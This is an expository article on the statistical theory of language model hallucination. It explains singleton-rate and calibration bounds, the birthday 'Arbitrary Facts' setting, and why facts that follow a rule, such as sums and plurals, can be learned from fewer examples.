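# Arbitrary facts and systematic knowledge in the statistical bounds on language model hallucination

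## What the bounds say and where the distinction comes from

Hallucination is the usual name for a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot replied that it did not know.

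A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every string of words, and sampling from the distribution produces new text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to give a very large body of text as high a probability as possible, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and, ideally, makes fewer errors.

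Some of a language model's false statements come straight from its training text. But theoretical work since 2023 has shown that errors would remain even if every sentence in that text were true. The results are lower bounds on the share of false output from a base model that fits its training text well. The best-known bound depends on the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. It covers facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, but not facts like 17 being less than 252395, which anyone who has learned to compare numbers can work out.

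A model that always outputs "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of text as a whole. Proving the bounds therefore requires a condition that excludes such models, namely calibration.

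### Calibration and abstention

The statistician A. P. Dawid used a weather forecaster to explain calibration in 1982. Her forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same match holds for every other probability she announces. This is a modest standard, because a forecaster can meet it by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning, which is of little use to anyone.

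*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) extends the idea of calibration to models that generate text. A model is calibrated if the claims it generates with any given probability have, on average, that same probability in the text its training data came from. The definition compares the probabilities of claims rather than words because one fact can be phrased in many ways. Miscalibration, written δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

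The 2023 analysis did not account for abstentions, which are answers such as "I don't know". The 2025 analysis counts them as valid answers, so a model can always avoid an error by abstaining. Pretraining will not necessarily lead it to do so, because a base model fitted to its training text abstains about as often as abstentions appear in that text.

### Counting the facts seen only once

If a fact follows no pattern and the training text never mentions it, the model cannot have learned it. The missing mass measures how common such facts are. It is the probability that the next fact drawn from the training distribution is one not yet seen. It can't be counted directly because it concerns facts absent from the data. Alan Turing found that it can be estimated by the share of observations that occur exactly once, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

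Suppose a training text consists of ten birthday notices. Three give Ada's birthday, two give Ben's, two give Chloe's, and Dev, Elif and Femi have one each. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of notices, which is 3/10. The next notice therefore has an estimated 30% chance of being about somebody new. This estimate is reasonable because, if one notice is removed at random, the fact it states is missing from the other nine only if it was a singleton, which happens three times in ten.

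The estimate is rough with ten examples but becomes more accurate with more data. A lemma in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) bounds the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass by 4.42·√(ln(5/γ)/N), where N is the number of training examples and γ is the chance that the bound fails. For a million examples and γ = 1%, the gap is at most about 1.1 percentage points.

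Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to expect many singletons even in a training text the size of the web. First, developers try to remove duplicates from their data. Second, in many natural collections, with word counts the classic example, a steady fraction of the items appears only once however large the collection becomes. Most of the singletons are unremarkable facts, like those in the minutes of a public meeting.

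### The first bound and its limit

Adam Kalai, then at Microsoft Research, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech first circulated their result in November 2023. In the notation used here, their simplest bound is

err ≥ sr − δ − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√N

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model's output is a plausible falsehood. The last two terms are usually small. For a million training examples 7/√N is 0.7 percentage points, and for most kinds of information the falsehoods one could invent outnumber the facts enormously. What remains is that a calibrated model errs at least about as often as facts occur once in its training text. If half of the posts about people's lunches report something found nowhere else, a calibrated model that makes up such posts should be wrong in about half of them.

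The ten notices illustrate the reasoning. About 30% of the probability in the real distribution lies on facts the model has not seen. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its output on unseen claims. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 30% will be false. The claim that the model cannot tell them apart assumes regularity, which means that after training no unseen claim is much more likely to be true than the average unseen claim.

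Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, break this argument into steps to find which condition leads to hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate when the missing mass is large, and innovation leads to hallucination with high probability under the same regularity assumption. A model could therefore be badly calibrated without hallucinating any less. To avoid errors of this kind, it would have to stop producing unseen claims altogether, and collecting more data does not change that as long as the model keeps innovating.

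In other respects the setting makes errors easier to avoid, since the training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one fact, and no prompts are misleading. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose error rate does not exceed the singleton rate, so no general bound can be much higher. Miao and Kearns later varied the novelty of training sets in simulations. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that they found hallucination rose with novelty, as the theory predicts.

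Kalai and Vempala limit their theorem to arbitrary facts, which one cannot infer from other facts in the training data. They exclude systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which a learner can predict once it has learned the rule from other examples. They write, "There is no statistical reason that LMs should hallucinate on systematic facts."

A "statistical" reason, in that sentence, is a shortage of information in the sample that would cause errors in any learner, whatever its design. A particular model may still get arithmetic wrong because of its architecture or training. Kalai and Vempala allow for this, and add that many people would call such a mistake an arithmetic error and not a hallucination. They also see no clear statistical argument that summaries must contain false statements, because a system with access to the source document could check each sentence against it and drop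 the ones that fail.

Kalai and Vempala close their paper with a puzzle that shows why the distinction is needed. Suppose nobody has ever written down the inequality 17 < 124398 or written a book with a certain title, and a model outputs both the inequality and the title. Both are absent from the training text, but the inequality is true and the title is a fabrication. People know that they may make up new inequalities, as long as the mathematics is right, but not new books. Counting what has appeared in the text does not capture this difference, but Kalai and Vempala think language models could conceivably represent it.

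### The general theorem of 2025

In September 2025 Kalai and Vempala, now with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, published a theorem that contains the earlier bound as a special case and is not restricted to arbitrary facts. It states that for any base model, and any training distribution free of errors,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- c is a prompt, such as "When was Ada born?", and prompts come from some fixed distribution.
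- V_c is the set of valid answers to c, including abstention. The number max|V_c| is the size of the largest such set over all prompts.
- E_c is the set of plausible but false answers to c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set.
- err is the error rate, as before: the probability that the model answers with a member of E_c.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate in a yes-or-no task, validity classification. (The letters abbreviate "is it valid".)
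- δ is miscalibration, which the theorem measures at a single threshold. Take the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E_c|. Then δ is the difference between the total probability of those answers under the model and under the training distribution.

Validity classification is the task of telling valid answers from false ones. Half of the test cases are prompts with valid answers drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are prompts with false answers picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier by calling an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|. A model that reliably generated valid answers, in roughly the right proportions, would give them higher probabilities than false ones, so it would also classify well. Conversely, as Vempala (2025) said in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the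 paper, "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate." More precisely, a calibrated model will generate false answers if its probabilities do not separate them from valid ones.

The factor of 2 and the subtracted terms come from comparing the model's errors with the classifier's on each side of the threshold. The classifier wrongly accepts any false answer above the threshold. The model generates such an answer with a probability of more than 1/min|E_c|, while the answer makes up at most half that much of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier wrongly rejects valid answers below the threshold. If these make up 40% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also places 40% of its own output below the threshold, to within δ. Valid answers can account for only a small part of that, at most max|V_c|/min|E_c|, because there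 are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest must be false answers.

A birthday prompt has two valid answers, the right date and an abstention, and 364 false ones, so the theorem subtracts 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The 2023 formula, at its 99% confidence, would have subtracted 300/364, or 82 points, leaving little of the bound for dates. For birthdays that the training text never mentions, classification is no better than tossing a coin, so err_iiv is close to 1/2. If the text also seldom abstains, the error rate is close to 1.

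A model that always abstains is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. If abstentions make up 10% of the answers in the training distribution and 100% of the model's output, δ is 0.9. Twice err_iiv is also 0.9, since the classifier rejects every real answer, so the bound is zero or negative.

The theorem applies to facts with or without a pattern, including spelling, arithmetic, chemistry and birthdays. The minimum error rate it gives depends on how hard it is to tell valid answers from false ones. The singleton bound follows from the theorem only where that task is hard because there is no pattern to find. In that case, 2·err_iiv is at least about as large as the singleton rate, so counting singletons gives a minimum error rate. Where there is a pattern, this relation can fail. If every inequality in a training text occurs exactly once, the singleton rate among inequalities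 is 1, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can classify all of them correctly, seen or unseen. Its err_iiv is then zero, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the distinction with photographs of pets. Given enough pictures labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs. If each picture is instead labeled with the animal's birthday, no algorithm, however advanced, will learn to predict the birthdays. Spelling and matching parentheses can be learned from examples, as the cat and dog labels can, which is why large models seldom get them wrong.

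A high err_iiv can also have causes other than a missing pattern. Kalai and colleagues discussed poor models, which cannot express a rule or have not learned it; questions whose answers require too much computation; prompts unlike anything in the training data; and falsehoods in that data. The revised paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, restates the theorem, first without prompts and then with them, and includes the proof. In it, they analyse statistical complexity, meaning the absence of a succinct pattern, and poor models. They acknowledge that false training data can cause hallucinations, but drop the discussion of computational difficulty and unfamiliar prompts. The theorem's scope is the same as before, so only the emphasis has changed.

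### Why the bounds concern base models

Neither result makes hallucination inevitable for every system that answers questions. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a counterexample that anyone could build, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It returns the chemical symbol for gold, calculates 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to any question outside its range. Because it makes no errors, the theorem implies that its miscalibration must be large wherever 2·err_iiv is large. The miscalibration arises because the system abstains far more often than ordinary text does.

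Pretraining discourages this sort of miscalibration. Developers minimise a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a passage x. If the model puts too much total probability on the answers above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so δ is zero wherever training has reached a local minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. The argument does not require the model to be accurate.

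Measurements fit this account fairly well. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. Base models were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Models instruction-tuned with reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, were not well calibrated either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, while a standard measure of calibration error rose by 13.1%.

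These studies measure calibration across all levels of confidence, which is more than the theorem requires. Good results for base models therefore make a small δ plausible even though the studies don't measure it directly, especially when the models answer straight away. The assumption has much less support for post-trained models. The lower bound therefore does not constrain them, but this does not make them reliable. A model can be miscalibrated because it abstains whenever it is unsure, like the database with its calculator, or because it states wrong answers with great confidence.

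## Birthdays: facts with no pattern

A stranger's birthday is the standard example of an arbitrary fact, and Kalai and colleagues return to it throughout their 2025 paper. They begin with a small trial from 11 May 2025, in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three separate attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three dates were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

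The trial illustrates the kind of error that the singleton bound concerns, but it does not test the bound. DeepSeek-V3, as offered in the company's app, is a post-trained assistant, and there is little reason to assume that such a model is calibrated. Three answers about one man are too few to give an error rate, and the trial does not show how often his birthday appeared in the training text, if at all. A proper test needs control over the training data, which Miao and Kearns (2025) had in their simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.

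### The Arbitrary Facts model

The 2025 theorem on birthdays rests on a simplified setting, the Arbitrary Facts model. It has these parts:

- Prompts c come from a fixed distribution μ(c). A question about Einstein's birthday has a higher probability than the same question about a private person.
- Each prompt has a set of possible answers, R_c. For a birthday these are the 365 dates of the year.
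- Each prompt has one correct answer, a_c. It comes from a uniform random draw over R_c, independent of the correct answers to all other prompts.
- Each prompt has a fixed probability of getting an answer, α_c. The training text gives the correct answer with probability α_c and otherwise abstains.

Only the correct answers are random. Everything else is fixed in advance and may be built into the learning algorithm, including how often each name comes up and how often people decline to answer. The lower bound holds even for an algorithm that lacks only the dates.

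This describes birthdays fairly well in several respects. A person has only one, and knowing a thousand other people's birthdays normally doesn't help you find it. The distribution μ accounts for differences in fame. Many documents mention Einstein's birthday, while a private person's may be published only once, in an obituary.

The setting leaves out other features of birthdays. Births are not spread quite evenly over the year, and 29 February comes only in leap years. Two people can have the same name, which gives one prompt two correct answers. Twins share a birthday, and a woman called June is more likely than most to have been born in June. Patterns like these last two can lower error rates, because they help a learner predict birthdays. The setting also allows only one way of writing each date, and its test prompts come from the same distribution as its training prompts, although users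 may ask a chatbot about quite different people from those in its training text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher where these last two simplifications fail.

A prompt is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, no matter how many others are abstentions. In the earlier example of ten birthday notices, Dev, Elif and Femi had one each. If Femi's notice had read "I don't know Femi's birthday", only Dev and Elif would be singletons, and sr would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. The missing mass likewise becomes the probability that the next example answers a prompt that no earlier example has answered.

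### A bound from each side

Kalai and colleagues prove two bounds for this setting. The lower bound applies to every algorithm that takes N training examples and outputs a language model. With a probability of at least 99% over the random birthdays and the random training examples,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The upper bound applies to one particular algorithm, whose output is perfectly calibrated. For this algorithm, again with a probability of at least 99%,

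err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

The algorithm in the upper bound memorizes every birthday in its training data. When asked about a person whose birthday it has seen, it gives the date with probability α_c and otherwise abstains, as the training text does. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the text would and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. It never errs about people it has seen, but 364 in 365 of its guesses about others are wrong. The subtracted term, sr/365 for birthdays, accounts for the correct guesses. The output is calibrated because all dates for an unseen person have the same probability, so any probability threshold includes either all of them or none, and their total probability matches that of an answer in the training text.

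Like the calibrated model in the 2023 paper, this algorithm rules out a lower bound much above the singleton rate. If a calibrated base model gets birthdays wrong much more often than that, it must have another defect, such as failing to retain dates from its training text.

If the singleton rate sr is 0.2, each person has 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, then with a million training examples the lower bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.1179, or about 0.077, and the upper bound is about 0.212. With a billion examples, 200 million people would have birthdays that appear exactly once. The sampling term falls from 0.1179 to 0.005, so the lower bound rises to about 0.189 and the upper bound falls to about 0.200. The lowest error rate that a calibrated learner can achieve is then known to within about one percentage point. More data can narrow the gap only to about half a percentage point, because the 2/364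 term in the lower bound does not depend on the number of examples.

The lower bound is informative only when a question has many possible wrong answers. A question about someone's month of birth has only 11, which lowers the bound by 2/11, or about 18 percentage points. With a billion examples and sr = 0.2, the bound falls to about 0.013. The memorizing algorithm's true error rate is about 0.18, because it guesses wrong for 11 out of 12 people it has not seen. The theorem still holds for months, but the bound is too far below the true error rate to be of much use to a developer.

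Kalai and colleagues say that when the singleton rate is 0.2, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure is a share of responses, not of people, because the theorem weights each person by how often prompts ask about them. In the ten notices, three of the six people are singletons, but sr is 0.3. A user who asks only about celebrities may never see an error, even though nearly every date the memorizing algorithm gives for people missing from the training text is wrong.

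### Abstaining on unseen people

In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that a training text free of errors and full of abstentions would prevent most hallucinations. Suppose that 40% of prompts concern people whose birthdays no training example gives, and that the text abstains on half of such prompts. The missing mass is then 0.2, and the memorizing algorithm invents a date in about 20% of its responses. If the text abstained on 90% of those prompts, the missing mass would be 0.04 and the algorithm would invent a date in about 4% of its responses. More abstention in the text lowers the error rate, but a calibrated model will sometimes answer such questions as long as the text sometimes does.

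The algorithm makes no errors if it memorizes as before but abstains on every person not in its training data. Like always abstaining, this raises δ. Here δ rises to about sr, which cancels the singleton rate in the lower bound. With sr = 0.2 and a billion examples, any model that never invents a birthday must have a δ of at least 0.189.

An algorithm that answered "1 January" for everyone it had not seen would also have a large δ, but those answers would still be wrong about 364 times in 365.

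### Why a classifier does no better than chance

The upper bound follows directly from the algorithm that achieves it. To get the lower bound from the general theorem, Kalai and colleagues need to show that 2·err_iiv is at least about as large as the singleton rate. They work instead with the missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate, and show that any classifier is wrong half the time on average on people whose birthdays are missing from the training data.

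In the setting as described, the birthdays come first, then the training data, and then the trained model. If no training example gives Zoe's birthday, the training data and the model would have been the same whatever her birthday was. We can therefore treat her birthday as drawn after training without changing any probability. Kalai and colleagues call this reordering "the key trick". By the time of the draw, the model is fixed, and so is the list of dates it would accept for Zoe when used as a classifier.

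Let the list contain k dates. Zoe's true birthday is missing from it with probability 1 − k/365, in which case the classifier wrongly rejects the true date. A false date chosen at random is on the list with probability k/365, in which case the classifier wrongly accepts it. True and false dates have equal weight in the test, so the expected error is

½ · (1 − k/365) + ½ · (k/365) = ½

for every value of k. A classifier that rejects all dates is right about every false date and wrong about the true one. A classifier that accepts only the 92 dates in June, July and August rejects the true date about 75% of the time and accepts a false one about 25% of the time. The size of the network and the method of training can change which dates are on the list, but they cannot change the average.

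Summing these errors over all unseen people gives an expected err_iiv of at least half the missing mass.

A bound that holds on average may not hold with 99% probability, because a classifier might be lucky with many people at once. Kalai and colleagues first show that no unseen person is likely to account for a large share of the answered prompts. With a million examples, the chance that the training data is missing anyone who accounts for more than about 20 answered prompts per million is less than one in 300. The missing mass is therefore spread thinly over many people. Their birthdays are independent, so the good and bad luck nearly cancel. The proof makes this precise with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average.

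The bound is weak at a million examples mainly because of rounding in this part of the proof. If the two sources of chance share the 1% probability of failure as they do in the proof, the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass lowers the bound by at most 1.16 percentage points, and luck in the classifier's results lowers it by at most 1.58, for a total of 2.74. Kalai and colleagues replace both terms with a single expression that is simpler but larger, so the theorem subtracts 11.8 points. For sr = 0.2, the lower bound would be about 0.167 without the rounding, instead of 0.077. The rounding also makes the published bound negative below about 327,000 examples.

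### Where the proof fails for related answers

Zoe's birthday can safely be drawn after training only if the training data would have been the same whatever her birthday was. Suppose Zoe has a twin, Max. The training text gives Max's birthday as 4 May and mentions that the two are twins, but no example gives Zoe's birthday, so she still counts toward the missing mass. Yet if her birthday had been different, Max's would have been too, and the training text would have given another date. Drawing her birthday after training would break this link, so it is not equivalent to drawing it before.

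The error of ½ arose because the birthday was equally likely to be any of 365 dates, even to someone who had read the whole training text. That is no longer true for Zoe, since the text implies that her birthday is 4 May. A classifier that accepts only that date makes no errors about her, so the error falls from ½ to 0. If the text gave the birthday of at least one twin in every pair, the singleton rate could still be 0.2, but a learner that knew each person's twin could answer every question correctly and remain calibrated. The lower bound would then be false, since the singleton rate depends only on how often each birthday appears and doesn't account for one birthday revealing another.

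Answers can also be related more loosely. If the training text mentions Zoe's star sign, about 30 dates remain possible. A classifier that accepts those 30 never rejects her true birthday and accepts 29 of the 364 false ones, so its expected error is ½ · 29/364, or about 4%. For such prompts, the general theorem's lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore less than 8%. But a calibrated model that picks one of the 30 dates at random will be wrong 29 times out of 30. When this step of the proof fails, the model may still make nearly as many errors as before, even though the theorem no longer guarantees that many.

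The uneven spread of births over the year has a much smaller effect. If 52% of births fell in the busier half of the year, a classifier that accepted only dates in that half would be wrong about 49% of the time instead of 50%.

The argument about luck also requires the birthdays to be independent. If all the people missing from the training data shared one birthday, and the text gave no clue to it, the day could still be drawn after training, and the expected error for each person would still be ½. But a classifier that accepts only the first 182 days of the year would be either right about all of these people's true birthdays or wrong about all of them. Its error on these people would be about 25% in the first case and 75% in the second. Twice err_iiv would still equal the missing mass on average, but it would be well below it about half the time.

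In 2023, Kalai and Vempala assumed regularity rather than full independence. In its strict form, as Das and Srivastava put it, regularity makes all unseen statements equally likely to be factual given the training data. Birthdays do not quite satisfy the strict form. Once a notice has given Ada's birthday as 3 March, the statement that she was born on 5 May is unseen but certainly false, whereas the same statement about Zoe has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. Kalai and Vempala therefore allow some unseen statements to have a probability of zero, and measure regularity by comparing the most probable unseen statement with the average one. If half of all birthdays have been published, the most probable statement is about twice as likely as the average, which only doubles one of the subtracted terms. With the twins, the statement that Zoe was born on 4 May is certain, so it is hundreds of times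 as likely as the average, and the 2023 bound becomes useless too.

The 2025 setting avoids the difficulty with Ada by treating each person as a separate prompt with its own set of dates. However, it requires the dates to be independent and uniform, which is a stronger assumption about how birthdays relate to one another.

### How much data random facts require

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is learning theory's general measure of how many examples a learner may need. It describes a family of rules, each of which labels every statement as valid or false. The family shatters a set of statements if, for every possible way of labeling them, it contains a rule that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

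One simple family has a rule "a number is valid if it is below t" for each value of t. This family shatters any single number, because t can lie above or below it. It cannot shatter two numbers, because no rule labels the smaller one invalid and the larger one valid. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, however many numbers there are.

Every possible assignment of birthdays to people is a separate rule. A set can contain one statement for each person, such as "Ada was born on 1 January" and "Ben was born on 1 January". Any combination of these statements could be true and the rest false, so the family of rules shatters the set. A larger set would include two dates for at least one person, and both could not be true. The VC dimension is therefore exactly the number of people.

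In the worst case, the number of examples needed to learn a family grows roughly in proportion to its VC dimension. Kalai and colleagues therefore present arbitrary facts as a case of high VC dimension. Random labels cannot be described more briefly than by listing them, so a learner needs about as many examples as there are facts.

Suppose a million people come up equally often and every notice gives a birthday. After a million notices, the missing mass, or the share of people who have not yet appeared, is about 37%. It falls to about 5% after three million notices and to 1% after about 4.6 million. With ten million people, reaching each of these levels takes ten times as many notices. The singleton rate follows the missing mass closely, at about 37% after one million notices and about 5% after three million. A better architecture would not reduce these percentages, because the missing dates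 have to come from more text or from a source the model can consult.

VC dimension does not depend on how often each person comes up, but in real text some people come up far more often than others. If nine notices in ten concern a thousand celebrities, a learner will soon know the answer to nine prompts in ten, although the VC dimension is still a million. The singleton rate does depend on how often different people come up, and a developer can measure it in the training data, so it is the better guide to how many birthdays a particular base model will get wrong.

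## Sums, inequalities and plurals: facts that follow a rule

The singleton rate is a good guide to errors about birthdays because one person's birthday normally gives no clue to another's. It is a poor guide to errors about sums because they follow a rule. There are 810 billion ways to pair two six-digit numbers, so most of their sums have probably never appeared in any text. If a developer counted each sum in a training text as a separate fact, a large share would be singletons, even though a child who has worked through a few hundred exercises can add two numbers that nobody has added before.

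Column addition reduces every sum to a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A text with a few thousand long sums uses each entry in that table many times, even if no long sum occurs twice.

Comparing whole numbers is even simpler. The number with more digits is larger, and if two numbers have the same length, the larger one has the larger digit in the first place where they differ. A learner can pick up this rule from inequalities like 572 < 120523 and then apply it to 17 < 252395, even if that inequality never appeared in training. Each inequality therefore gives information about the others, as one twin's birthday does about the other's.

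Most English plurals also follow a rule. Someone who has read "wug" once, in the singular, can write "wugs" without having seen it. Some plurals are exceptions. Nothing about "ox" suggests that its plural is "oxen" when the plural of "fox" is "foxes". An irregular plural is an arbitrary fact in a mostly systematic part of the language. Many irregular nouns, such as "child", "man" and "foot", are common, so their plurals appear often in a large text and are easier to learn. A rare irregular noun that a model has seen only in the singular is harder, because applying the rule gives the wrong plural.

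### How many examples a rule requires

Learning theory has a standard guarantee for learners that choose among a finite number of rules. Let H be the list of candidate rules and |H| its length, and suppose that the true rule is on the list. The learner sees n examples, drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions it will face later. A rule is consistent if it gives the right answer to all n examples. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, every consistent rule errs on at most

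(ln|H| + ln(1/γ)) / n

of new questions. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin credit the result to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a share ε of questions. A bad rule answers one random question correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, so it answers n of them correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them is consistent with the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to γ and solving for ε gives the formula. Mittal (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, describes the idea as elimination, because a rule that errs often will probably fail on one of the examples, and the learner can then discard it. The true rule is never discarded, so at least one rule always remains, and the learner can choose any that do.

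Addition with an unknown modulus shows how the guarantee differs from a count of singletons. It works like a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock because the count starts again at 12. Suppose the count starts again at an unknown number m between 1,001 and 2,000, which gives 1,000 candidate rules. Each question asks for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 999, so there are a million questions. The answer is the ordinary sum if that is below m, and the ordinary sum minus m otherwise.

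The learner sees 1,000 questions with their answers, all of them different. Every fact in its training data is a singleton, and a learner that could only repeat what it had seen would know one answer in a thousand. But ln 1,000 is 6.91 and, for γ = 0.01, ln(1/γ) is 4.61, so the guarantee is 11.51/1,000. With 99% probability, any consistent rule errs on at most about 1.2% of new questions. (Distinct questions are not quite independent draws, but this only makes elimination easier. Once a bad rule has answered some questions correctly, its errors make up a larger share of those that remain.)

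The learner will usually do much better than this. If m is 1,500, about one question in eight has an ordinary sum of at least 1,500, and the learner can work out m from a single such example, such as 900 + 800 = 200. After that it will never make another mistake. If m is 1,990, only 45 of the million questions have a sum that large, and the 1,000 examples will probably include none of them. The learner then cannot determine m, but the questions it might get wrong are rare.

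Now keep the same million questions and replace each answer with a random number from 0 to 1,499. The two cases compare as follows.

| | Addition with an unknown modulus | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions seen, out of a million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Singleton rate | 100% | 100% |
| Number of candidate rules | 1,000 | 1,500 multiplied by itself a million times |
| Bits needed to write the rule down | about 10 | about 10.6 million |
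| Errors on new questions | at most about 1.2%, with 99% probability | about 99.9%, if the learner always answers |

With random answers, every possible table of a million answers is a separate candidate. The logarithm of their number is about 7.3 million, so the formula gives an error rate of at most about 7,300, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The published lower bound for arbitrary facts is also uninformative here, because it is negative for so few examples. But as with unseen birthdays, no guess can beat chance, which is one in 1,500 here.

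The difference comes from the number of bits needed to write the rule down. According to course notes from the University of Washington, a consistent rule that takes fewer than b bits to write down has an error rate of at most (b · ln 2 + ln(1/γ))/n, again with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 10 bits and 1,000 examples, this is also about 1.2%. The bound doesn't depend on how many facts the rule covers, so 1,000 examples would still be enough if addition were extended to a billion questions, provided the examples came from the larger set.

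The same calculation works for inequalities. Suppose a learner knows how to compare numbers digit by digit, but not how the ten digit symbols rank by value. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings. After 1,000 examples, there is a 99% probability that any ranking consistent with all of them errs on at most about 2% of new comparisons.

Grammar is easier to learn than birthdays because it has a more "succinct" description and a lower VC dimension, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT in March 2026.

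### Is there really no statistical reason for errors?

The guarantee supports Kalai and Vempala's claim that there is no statistical reason for language models to hallucinate on systematic facts, provided the learner has seen enough examples of the rule. With ten examples instead of 1,000, the modulus formula gives an error bound of 1.15, which guarantees nothing. A learner that has seen too few examples of a rule lacks information about it, which is a statistical reason for error in Kalai and Vempala's sense. Learning a rule takes fewer examples than learning birthdays, because the number required depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how many facts it covers. A web-sized text contains plenty of examples of English plurals, but it may contain too few examples of plurals in a language that people seldom write.

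Even when a model has plenty of examples and the lower bound on its error rate falls to zero, its actual error rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The general theorem of 2025 relies on a reduction from classification to generation, so it shows only that poor classification implies errors in generation. A model that classifies well may still generate badly. Horokh and Rizzo's notes describe next-word prediction as "at least as hard as classification", and it can be much harder.

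A hypothetical model adds three-digit numbers but often drops a carry. Asked for 147 + 255, it gives 50% probability to the right answer, 402, and 50% to 302. For every other sum, it also splits the probability evenly between the right answer and one near miss. In this example, each question has 999 plausible wrong answers, and the training text always gives the right answer.

This model is calibrated even though it is wrong half the time. Among the answers to which it gives a probability of 50%, half are always right and half are always wrong, so their average frequency in the training text is also 50%. It is also an excellent classifier, because it accepts only the right answer and the near miss and rejects the other 998. The test draws false answers uniformly at random, so the near miss makes up only about 1 in 999 false cases, and err_iiv is about 0.05%. The theorem's lower bound on the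 error rate is therefore no higher than zero, while the true rate is 50%. Most false answers to a sum are easy to reject, so rejecting random ones is weak evidence that a model can add.

The finite-class guarantee puts an upper limit on errors only under certain assumptions. One is that the true rule is among the candidates. A later section covers models that cannot express the rule they need, as can happen when they count letters. Another assumption is that the learner picks a candidate consistent with the examples. Neural networks have an enormous number of candidates. A small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. The formula would therefore require more than 22 million examples before it guaranteed anything. If such a network learns addition from a few thousand examples,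 the reason must be that training favors simple rules over the many complicated ones that fit equally well, which the theorem does not establish.

The remaining assumption, stated explicitly in course notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), is that test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke to show what can go wrong without it. In the puzzle, a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The past sums don't settle which rule the person was following, and the two rules give different answers for 68 + 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

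A learner that chose quus would satisfy the finite-class guarantee, because it would never be wrong on questions like those it trained on, with both numbers below 57. The guarantee does not cover 68 + 57. One could appeal to description length and prefer plus because quus takes more words to define, but which function takes more words depends on the language used for the definitions. Either way, something other than the examples has to favor ordinary addition.

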